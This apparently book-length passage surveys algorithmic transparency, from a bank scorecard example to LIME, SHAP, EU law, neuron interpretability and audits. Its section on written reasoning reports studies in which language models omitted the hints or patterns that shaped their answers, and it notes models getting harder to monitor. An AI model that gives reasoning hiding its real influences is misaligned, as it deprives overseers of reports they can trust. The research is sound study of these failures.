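Klenk accepts that transparency can manipulate but rejects this argument for it. It is normal for people to follow norms and treat them as objective, and Klenk sees no reason to call this tendency a weakness. If the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone described it. Disclosure may not free people from the system, but on Klenk's account this isn't the same as harming them, and there is no evidence that they would have overthrown it if the company had said nothing.

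Klenk's own test concerns why the organisation chose a particular way to inform people. An influence is manipulative if the person exerting it wants it to work but doesn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the audience. A bank that explains its scorecard in a video is manipulating people if it chose the video because it makes the bank look friendly, but not if it chose it because videos help people understand. Indifference to whether people understand is enough, even without evil intentions.

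This explains what is wrong with the bank's soothing paragraph about "your overall financial profile". But Klenk accepts the odd implication that an organisation can manipulate people with a disclosure that happens to inform them perfectly well, while a disclosure that baffles them isn't manipulative if the organisation meant to help. Motives are also hard for outsiders to establish. A regulator would do better to test whether applicants who have watched the video can work out how to qualify.

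Wang's worry still applies, though less strongly. An applicant who learns that two more years in her job would raise her score to 100 has a good reason to stay, and may never ask why the bank counts years in the job. If the bank also published its reasons for each criterion, and evidence that the criterion predicts repayment, she would have something to dispute.

### Open source, open weights and the missing data

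For ordinary software, "open source" means anyone may read, use, change and share the source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition, extended it to AI in October 2024. Its Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to let people use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

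The dispute is over that last item, because the definition requires information about the training data but not always the data itself. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that nobody can fully study or modify a trained model without the data that shaped it. The OSI replied that developers sometimes can't lawfully share their data, such as medical records, and that copyright law differs between countries. A rule that required all the data would exclude nearly every useful system. Both sides have a point, but they have different purposes in mind. Someone who wants to adapt a model to a new language can do a lot with its weights, but finding out why a model marks down the self-employed requires the training data.

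Few well-known releases meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable "open" models and found that none came with the data information the OSI asks for. Some complete releases exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

Calling a system open source while withholding what the term implies is known as "openwashing". Meta, for example, described its Llama models as open source although the licence restricted how people could use them and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The label can bring legal benefits as well as goodwill. Article 53 of the EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from having to provide documentation to authorities and other companies if they publish the weights and information on the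 architecture and use, and the model doesn't pose systemic risks. They must still publish a summary of the training data, but not the data itself. A model can therefore qualify as open source in EU law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### What outsiders learned from X's code

In March 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of the code that selects posts for its users' feeds, which showed outsiders how the process was organised. For each user, the program gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimated how likely the user was to react to each post in various ways. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results. The company also published the weights, which included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for reporting the post.

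Take a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report. Counting only these, its score is

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 − 0.001 × 369 = 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.369 = −0.049

so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report outweighs everything else. The figures also show that the company valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. This is a real finding about its priorities, and it's useful to critics who think that such a formula rewards provocation, as well as to anyone who wants to game the feed.

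Readers of the code also found labels that recorded whether the author of a post was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. An engineer said the labels were only used to collect statistics, and the company deleted them. Outsiders couldn't check the engineer's claim by running the system, because the company had withheld the trained network and its data. They could see how the program combined the probabilities, but not why the network gave a particular post a 2 per cent chance of a reply.

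In January 2026, X published the code of a successor built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. According to its documentation, the engineers had removed every hand-designed feature and left the network to learn what matters from each user's history. The new code is probably easier to read because it contains fewer special rules, but those rules were the part a reader could understand. The network's parameters have replaced them, so people can learn less from the code even though it is just as open.

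### Outside scrutiny and misuse

The best evidence that publication makes systems safer comes from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy steals the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* how the field came to agree with him after long disputes with industry. They grant that hiding a well-protected system makes an attacker's work harder. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because criminals may find a hidden flaw before anyone who would report it. Researchers who publish flaws also teach other designers what to avoid.

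Hall and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything at once. Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw privately and publish it later, so that the developer has time to fix it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier has pointed out that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers promptly fix the flaws they find. The bank might put its scorecard online, for example, and receive no comments.

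The analogy with software is weaker for the weights of powerful AI models. A software company can release a patch that protects the users who install it. Once people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer can't see how people use them or cut off access. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, the developer may have no way to fix the attacker's copy.

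*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The paper found too little evidence to assess this for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk is still the right test, but models have become far more capable since then, so the lack of evidence in 2024 is no reason to be confident that a model released now adds little risk.

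Mozilla estimates that open models reach the abilities of the best closed ones after about four months. Mozilla promotes open source, but the research group Epoch AI arrives at a similar gap. If that continues, a company that keeps dangerous weights private mostly gives others time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. The delay may help a great deal, but only if people use it.

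Developers can also publish some information about a model and withhold the rest. Design goals, test results, known failures and a description of the data help outsiders judge a model and, with some redaction, give little help to an attacker. Developers can let selected researchers examine the weights without publishing them. The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold weights and a few technical details, but it hardly explains why companies are reluctant to disclose energy use or the countries where people use their models. If the bank checks documents, applicants can't easily game a published scorecard by faking a lower debt, and an applicant who really pays off a loan to raise her score has become a better risk.

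## Explaining decisions and inner workings

A model card or published weights may satisfy a researcher, but an applicant turned down by a bank usually wants to know why. If the bank's model is simple enough to read, the bank can explain the decision from the calculation itself. Otherwise, it can give a post-hoc explanation. Researchers are also learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but so far this helps developers and safety researchers more than it helps applicants.

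### Models that people can read

The scorecard is one kind of readable model. Another is a decision tree, in which each answer to a question such as "Is the income above 45?" leads to another question or to a decision. For pneumonia, Caruana's team used a more flexible kind, an additive model, which has a curve for each input instead of a single parameter and adds up the heights of the curves. With such a model, the bank could award 10 points for each of the first five years in a job and none after that. The scorecard has to award the same 10 points for every year, so thirty years in a job earns 300 points, enough to cancel out a debt of 100,000. A lender who saw that on a graph would probably want to change it.

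A model can be hard to understand even if its type is usually readable. A decision tree with 5,000 branches is about as hard to follow as a small neural network. In 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described a stricter standard, under which a person should be able to work through the whole model in a reasonable time. The inputs also have to mean something to the reader. A three-parameter formula explains little if one of its inputs is a "behaviour index" from another company's secret program.

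A readable model's explanation can't misrepresent the model, because the explanation is the calculation. Rudin pointed out that no post-hoc explanation can match a black box in every case. If one did, a bank could discard the black box and use the explanation to make its decisions. An explanation that gives the same answer as the black box for 90 per cent of loan applicants is wrong about the model for the other 10 per cent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

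If a bank finds that a readable model is nearly as accurate as a black box on its own records, it has little reason to use the black box and explain its decisions afterwards. Post-hoc methods are for cases where a readable model is much less accurate, such as reading hospital scans.

### Two ways to explain one refusal

The applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three years in the job scored 80 and needed 100. The bank can explain her rejection with a counterfactual, a change to her application that would have led to approval. If her income had been 50, her score would have been 100 − 30 + 30 = 100. If she had been in the job for five years, it would have been 80 − 30 + 50 = 100. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a bank can give them without revealing its model.

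Counterfactuals can mislead people when one input affects another. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays 50. Her years in the job fall to zero, so her score is 100 − 30 + 0 = 70, lower than before. She would need a new job that paid 65. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan made this criticism in 2020. They added that somebody has to decide which changes count as small, since income in thousands and years in a job have no common scale.

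The other way is to compare the applicant with a reference person and divide the difference between their scores among the inputs. The bank's average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and five years in the job, and scores 100 − 24 + 50 = 126.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Parameter × difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 2 × (−10) | −20 |
| Debt | 10 | 8 | −3 × 2 | −6 |
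| Years in the job | 3 | 5 | 10 × (−2) | −20 |
| Total | | | | −46 |

The contributions account for the whole difference, since 126 − 46 = 80. They also show that debt was a minor reason, because an average debt would have raised her score only to 86.

That conclusion depends on whom she is compared with. Compared with someone who has no debt, her debt lowers her score by 30 points. Compared with an approved applicant who scores 111, with an income of 40, a debt of 3 and four years in the job, her income makes no difference, her debt lowers her score by 21 points and her years in the job lower it by 10. The bank could truthfully name either income or debt as a main reason for the refusal, so it should tell her whom it compared her with.

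The contributions are exact because the scorecard is linear, so changing one input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. The bank can multiply each difference by its parameter, and the results add up to the gap between the scores. In the neural network, the effect of debt varies, so any single figure for it summarizes many different effects. A counterfactual for the network is exact only for the altered application that the bank tried. If the network would approve her with an income of 50, it might still reject her with 55.

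### How LIME and SHAP work

Two methods dominate post-hoc explanation. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right for cases similar to the one in question. For a refused applicant, it works like this:

1. Create several thousand invented variants of her application by changing the inputs at random.
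2. Run the network on each variant and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble her real application.
4. Fit a short linear formula, much like the scorecard, to the weighted results.
5. Report that formula's parameters as the reasons for her score.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members:

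1. Choose a reference, such as the average applicant.
2. Replace the reference values with the applicant's own values, one input at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every order in which one could replace the inputs.
4. Average the changes for each input over all the orders.

Every order gives the same contributions for the scorecard, −20, −6 and −20, but the order matters for a network. For example, the unit in the bank's network that computes 2 × debt − income passes on zero for the average applicant, because 16 − 50 is negative. For someone with an income of 15 and a debt of 10, it passes on 5.

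| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 1 | 4 |
| Debt first, then income | 5 | 0 |
| Average, which SHAP reports | 3 | 2 |

The SHAP contributions still add up to 5, but neither is the effect of any particular change. With 100 inputs there are more than 10³⁰ combinations of values to try, so SHAP programs usually estimate the averages from a sample or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

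LIME would rank debt above income for the same person, whereas SHAP ranks income above debt. Close to her actual figures, another thousand of debt raises the unit's output by 2 and another thousand of income lowers it by 1. Both rankings are right, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to her application, and SHAP divides up the difference between the unit's output for her and its output for the average applicant.

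Explanations like these can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. But the researchers had planted an error that anybody could recognise in a picture, and a misleading pattern in loan records would be harder to spot.

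### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Practitioners often find that explanation methods disagree. In a 2022 study by Krishna, Han and colleagues, 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction in their work. The field had no agreed way to resolve these conflicts, so many of the interviewees picked a favourite method. A bank could similarly choose whichever method made its refusals sound most reasonable.

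It is hard to tell which explanation of a network's output is right, because usually nobody knows the true reasons. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two requirements instead. A single method should give consistent explanations for related cases, and different methods should then agree in comparable contexts. LIME can fail the first requirement because it generates its variants at random, so two runs on one application may give different reasons. Schuster and Boge accept that methods can agree and all be wrong. A bank can partly guard against this by testing a method on a model it already understands. If the bank runs LIME on the scorecard and doesn't get roughly 2, −3 and 10, it shouldn't rely on LIME for the network.

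Some explanations have little to do with the model. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's output. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods then produced completely different maps, as they should have, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. A doctor could have found these maps convincing because they traced the outlines of things in the picture, which a program can do without any information about the network.

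An explanation can also conceal discrimination. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used data on reoffending and credit to build models that judged real people by race or sex alone. They designed the models to ignore race and sex on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. LIME then attributed the decisions to irrelevant features. The technique worked less well against SHAP, but SHAP still often failed to rank race or sex as the most important feature. A regulator who suspects a bank of this should compare its decisions on real applicants, because an explanation from a program that the bank controls is poor evidence that the bank doesn't discriminate.

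Explanations can also reveal personal data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) found that explanations calculated from a network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, could help an outsider work out whether a person's record was in the training data. For a bank's model, this could reveal that someone had borrowed from the bank. Explanations based on invented variants of the input, as in LIME, seemed to reveal less.

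The bank may worry more about revealing its formula. An applicant could reconstruct the whole scorecard from a single letter that gives the three contributions and the average applicant's figures. Dividing −20 by −10 gives the parameter for income, and the same division works for the other two. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) paid participants according to how an algorithm classified them from their phone use, much as some digital lenders assess borrowers. Participants who knew the rules changed how they used their phones, which made ordinary models less accurate. The researchers got better results from a model that gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake. A bank that fears gaming can use this kind of model and still explain its decisions.

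### Whether explanations help people decide

Even an accurate explanation may not improve a decision. Early experiments found that more detail could make an explanation less effective. Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Some saw only their grade, some also got a short account of how the algorithm corrected for biased graders, and some got the account plus the original grades and the calculation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had received only the short account. Adding the figures cancelled out the account's benefit. The experiment measured how much students trusted the system, but not whether the grades deserved that trust.

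Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested readable models in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants could see how a model weighed two features of each flat, such as its size. They were better than others at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at using them. Participants who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, for example about a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them.

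Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law school admission questions. The system was about as accurate as the participants, and together they did better than either alone. But adding explanations helped no more than showing how confident the system was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

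Those results led some researchers to conclude that explanations merely make a system more persuasive. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which explanations help. In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer in easy mazes, but in hard ones, people who saw the suggested route highlighted accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the highlighted line was much quicker than solving the maze. Raising the reward for correct answers also made people rely less on wrong advice.

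Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only insofar as it lets them check the answer, and that this explains the mixed results generally. A loan officer who learns only that debt accounted for most of a low score has nothing to check. But if the screen also shows the recorded debt and its source document, which neither LIME nor SHAP provides, the officer can compare the two in a minute and find any error.

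People also have to be willing to check. Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning problems with a chatbot that gave instructions, answers or both. People given direct answers did well while the chatbot was right, but those who had become used to them did badly when it started making mistakes. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the full explanation. For a similar purpose, a bank could ask officers to write down their own view of an application before they see the score, though this would slow them down.

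Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference to this gap. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found that people trusted explainable systems somewhat more. Explanations may therefore raise trust more reliably than they improve decisions. However, most of the experiments used artificial tasks and much weaker systems than today's, and few tested whether an explanation helps the applicant find an error or qualify next time, which is what matters most to her.

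### What the law requires

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must name the principal reasons, such as the applicant's income or short time in her job. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The main EU rules on explaining automated decisions are in data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of a system or an explanation of a particular result. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet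 Austria.

The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank could comply by telling the applicant how it uses her income, debt and years in the job, and that an income of 50 would have met the threshold.

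A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Because the explanation must cover the principles "actually applied", a bank that sent a customer LIME's approximation of a black-box network without checking that the two matched would risk describing principles it had not applied. This is an inference from the court's wording, since the court did not rule on LIME or any other method.

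The data protection right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an officer approve whatever the score suggests. If the officer really weighs the case, though, the applicant may still not be covered.

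Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

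The article requires the bank to explain its decision and what the AI system contributed, but not necessarily how the network arrived at the score. An officer who can give good reasons for a refusal could probably satisfy the article even if nobody understands the network.

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act. The European Parliament and Council kept that date when they amended the Act in July, but they postponed until 2 December 2027 the section that classifies credit scoring as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then. Even after that date, the exemption for older high-risk systems whose design doesn't change could exclude her. Until a court decides these points, the data protection right is the safer basis for a request.

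### Reading the neurons of large models

A chatbot's developers need to know both why it gave a particular answer and what it has learned, including things that no test has yet revealed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network has learned by studying what its parts do and how they interact. They can test an idea by switching off a part and seeing how the output changes, whereas LIME only probes the network from outside.

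The obvious parts to study are neurons, the units that each combine many inputs into one number. Studying them seemed hopeless for years because they appeared to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn to re-express the first network's activity as a combination of a few recognisable features from a long list. They have produced striking results, but like any post-hoc explanation, the second network may misrepresent the first.

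Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata examined the open language model Qwen3-32B and treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable even by the most generous measure.

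Cammarata's working hypothesis is that many of the seemingly unrelated jobs a neuron does have a common origin. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined two things at random. The percentages come from preliminary checks and depend on what the researcher counts as one job and how weak a response they include.

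*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, supports part of it with a different method. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in a Llama model responded both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. Only the output connects the two questions. The tool is John the Ripper, the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

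This is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does, but it weakens the conclusion that researchers can't make sense of such neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually meant altering many neurons, although most of these had some recognisable connection to the fact. A developer who wants to know why a model gives a false answer may therefore have to look at many neurons, even if each one is readable.

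The number of neurons somebody would have to read is a serious obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a neuron for Colorado, for example, has little to do with most random passages. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, and predictions based on the descriptions restored 73 per cent of the recoverable performance.

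Keeping 7.8 per cent of the activations still meant keeping 320 neurons in each layer for every word or piece of a word the model processed. In a model with forty layers, that would be 12,800 neurons for a single word. The problem also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent increase in error. The share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A network can thus consist mostly of understandable parts and still be too big for a person to understand as a whole. Any practical use of this research will need AI agents to do most of the reading and some way to check their work.

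Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a result can be explained with as few neurons as learned features. Needing fewer had seemed to be the one clear advantage of learned features. If the finding holds for the largest models, researchers can often study the network itself instead of training a second one to represent it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For now, a company that only wants to filter harmful messages should probably train the classifier. Neurons are more useful when there are no labelled examples because nobody yet knows what to look for, as with the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

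### Reasons that a model writes out

Many current chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This seems the easiest kind of explanation to follow, since anyone can read it. A loan officer who asks a chatbot to assess an application may get a page that compares the applicant's income with their debt and ends with a recommendation.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions as well, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length did better, but still usually omitted what had influenced them. Anthropic researchers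 (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it, because the answer then depends at least partly on the written steps. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

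A bank can still test the reasons a chatbot gives. If the chatbot recommends refusal because of a debt of 10, the bank can change the debt to 3, leave everything else the same, and ask again several times. If the recommendation never changes, either the debt wasn't the real reason or other reasons were enough without it. Either way, the bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that paying off her debt would get her the loan.

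## Auditing a system and judging whether transparency has done its work

Model cards and refusal letters usually come from the organisation that runs the system, so readers have to trust its account. An audit is a systematic check of a system against criteria set beforehand. A bank can have its own staff do one or hire an outside firm, and a regulator, journalist or researcher can do one without being paid by the bank. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call these internal, external and third-party auditors. The difference matters because a hired firm may want the bank's business again next year.

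An audit has five steps:

1. Fix the claim to check. Nobody can test "our scorecard is fair", but an auditor can test "the bank applied a threshold of 100 to every applicant this year".
2. Get access to the evidence that bears on the claim, in this case the stored applications, scores and decisions.
3. Test the claim, having decided beforehand what result would count against it.
4. Report the method and the result to people who can use them.
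5. Follow up, so that the bank repairs any fault and the auditor checks the repair.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor does at the bank | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submits invented applications and reads the results | How the model treats any kind of applicant, including kinds that have never applied | What the bank intended and what it knew |
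| Inner workings | Also reads the code and parameters | Which inputs the model uses and, if it is simple enough, its rule | Where the parameters came from |
| Development records | Reads the training data, the developers' goals and their test results | How a fault arose and whether the bank knew of it | How the finished model behaves |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least query access. The same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, so the records alone can't show how a particular model treats applicants. Auditors can also repeat the same queries after the bank replaces its model, and the bank can keep its formula private. But if the model is as simple as the scorecard, queries reveal the formula. An auditor who enters an income of 1 and zeros for everything else gets a score of 2, which is the parameter for income.

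Cen and Alur also hold that query results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the auditor's queries reach the version that customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution while it lasted.

Development records can expose choices that auditors could miss if they only queried the system. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Its own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders might have noticed angrier posts in their feeds, but they could not have worked out from those posts what weight the company had chosen or what its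 staff knew.

### Proving that a bank followed its rule without publishing it

Joshua Kroll and colleagues explained in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) how an organisation can prove that it followed a fixed rule while keeping the rule secret. At the bank, it could work like this:

1. Before it takes applications, the bank feeds its formula and a long random number into a standard program, which turns them into a short code. The bank publishes the code. Nobody can work back from the code to the formula, and the bank can't find another formula that gives the same code. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
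2. When the bank refuses an applicant, it also sends her a zero-knowledge proof. This is a file showing that the committed formula, applied to her data, gives this result. It reveals nothing else about the formula.
3. The applicant or her adviser runs the file through a checking program. If the bank committed to a threshold of 100 but refused her for scoring less than 110, the check fails.
4. In a dispute, a court can order the bank to reveal the formula to the judge alone, who compares it with the published code to make sure that the bank hasn't swapped it.

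The applicant can therefore hold the bank to its rule even though neither she nor the public ever sees it. But the proof covers only what the bank committed to. A bank with a racist formula could prove that it applied the formula consistently, and a proof based on a debt of 10 would be valid even if the true figure was 3. Kroll and colleagues want designers to decide in advance which properties a system should have and to build it so that they can prove those too. The proof can substitute for publishing the formula when the aim is to check that the bank treats everyone by the same rule, but it doesn't tell an applicant how far her debt has to fall.

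### An approval gap that the formula doesn't show

The scorecard contains no ethnic variable. Suppose an auditor nevertheless compares 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups and finds that the bank approved 60 in one group and 42 in the other. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. In American employment law, people often compare such ratios with a threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law on hiring software, describes it as a rule of thumb, not a law. A ratio below 0.8, like this one, is a reason to investigate.

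Reading the formula would not have revealed this gap, because the gap depends on who applies. Suppose everyone in both groups has an income of 45 and a debt of 5. They all get 90 − 15 = 75 points before the bank counts their years in the job, so those with three full years pass and those with two fail. If 60 people in one group have three full years but only 42 in the other do, perhaps because more of the second group arrived in the country recently, the ratio is 0.70. At a branch where both groups had equally long job records, the same formula would give a ratio of 1.

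The auditor also has to consider chance. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from an assumption and asks how often results like these would occur if it were true. If the bank really approved both groups at the same rate, a gap as large as 60 against 42 would turn up in about one sample in 90. With 6 approvals out of 10 against 4 out of 10, the ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption, because whoever disputes it must provide the evidence. A law could instead put the burden of proof on the bank, by requiring it to justify any ratio below 0.8.

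A gap that isn't due to chance may still be fair. If people who have just changed jobs default more often in both groups, the bank has a reason to refuse them that has nothing to do with ethnicity. The auditor can test this with repayment records, at least for the borrowers the bank approved, and can look for another input that predicts repayment equally well. Suppose counting years of continuous work instead of years in the current job raises approvals in the disadvantaged group from 42 to 51 and leaves the other group at 60. The ratio is then 0.85, and the bank would need to justify keeping the old input.

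A high ratio doesn't prove fairness either. The bank in the Bank Loan case required higher credit scores from Black applicants, but it could still reach a ratio of 1 if those applicants happened to have better scores.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain software to screen candidates or decide on promotions must have an independent auditor calculate ratios every year comparing the software's results by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software.

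About five months later, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Nobody knows how many of the others broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies to their software. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use identical software, the law may require only one of them to audit it. A missing report therefore doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

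Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been that even-handed, but the law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a bad result had good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

An audit can mislead even when its figures are reported honestly. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules forbid auditors to infer a candidate's race or sex, so the analysis by race or sex leaves out candidates who don't state them. Suppose that 25 of the 100 applicants in the bank's disadvantaged group had left the question blank and that the bank had approved 5 of them. The auditor would count 37 approvals among the other 75, or 49 per cent, and report a ratio of 0.82.

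In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. The auditors also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer it concerned.

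Better phone lines would solve only part of the problem, because candidates can hardly tell from their own rejection that software treats a whole group worse. The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* had reported that the department had no power to do this, but the state's auditors concluded that the law allowed it and that the department rarely tried.

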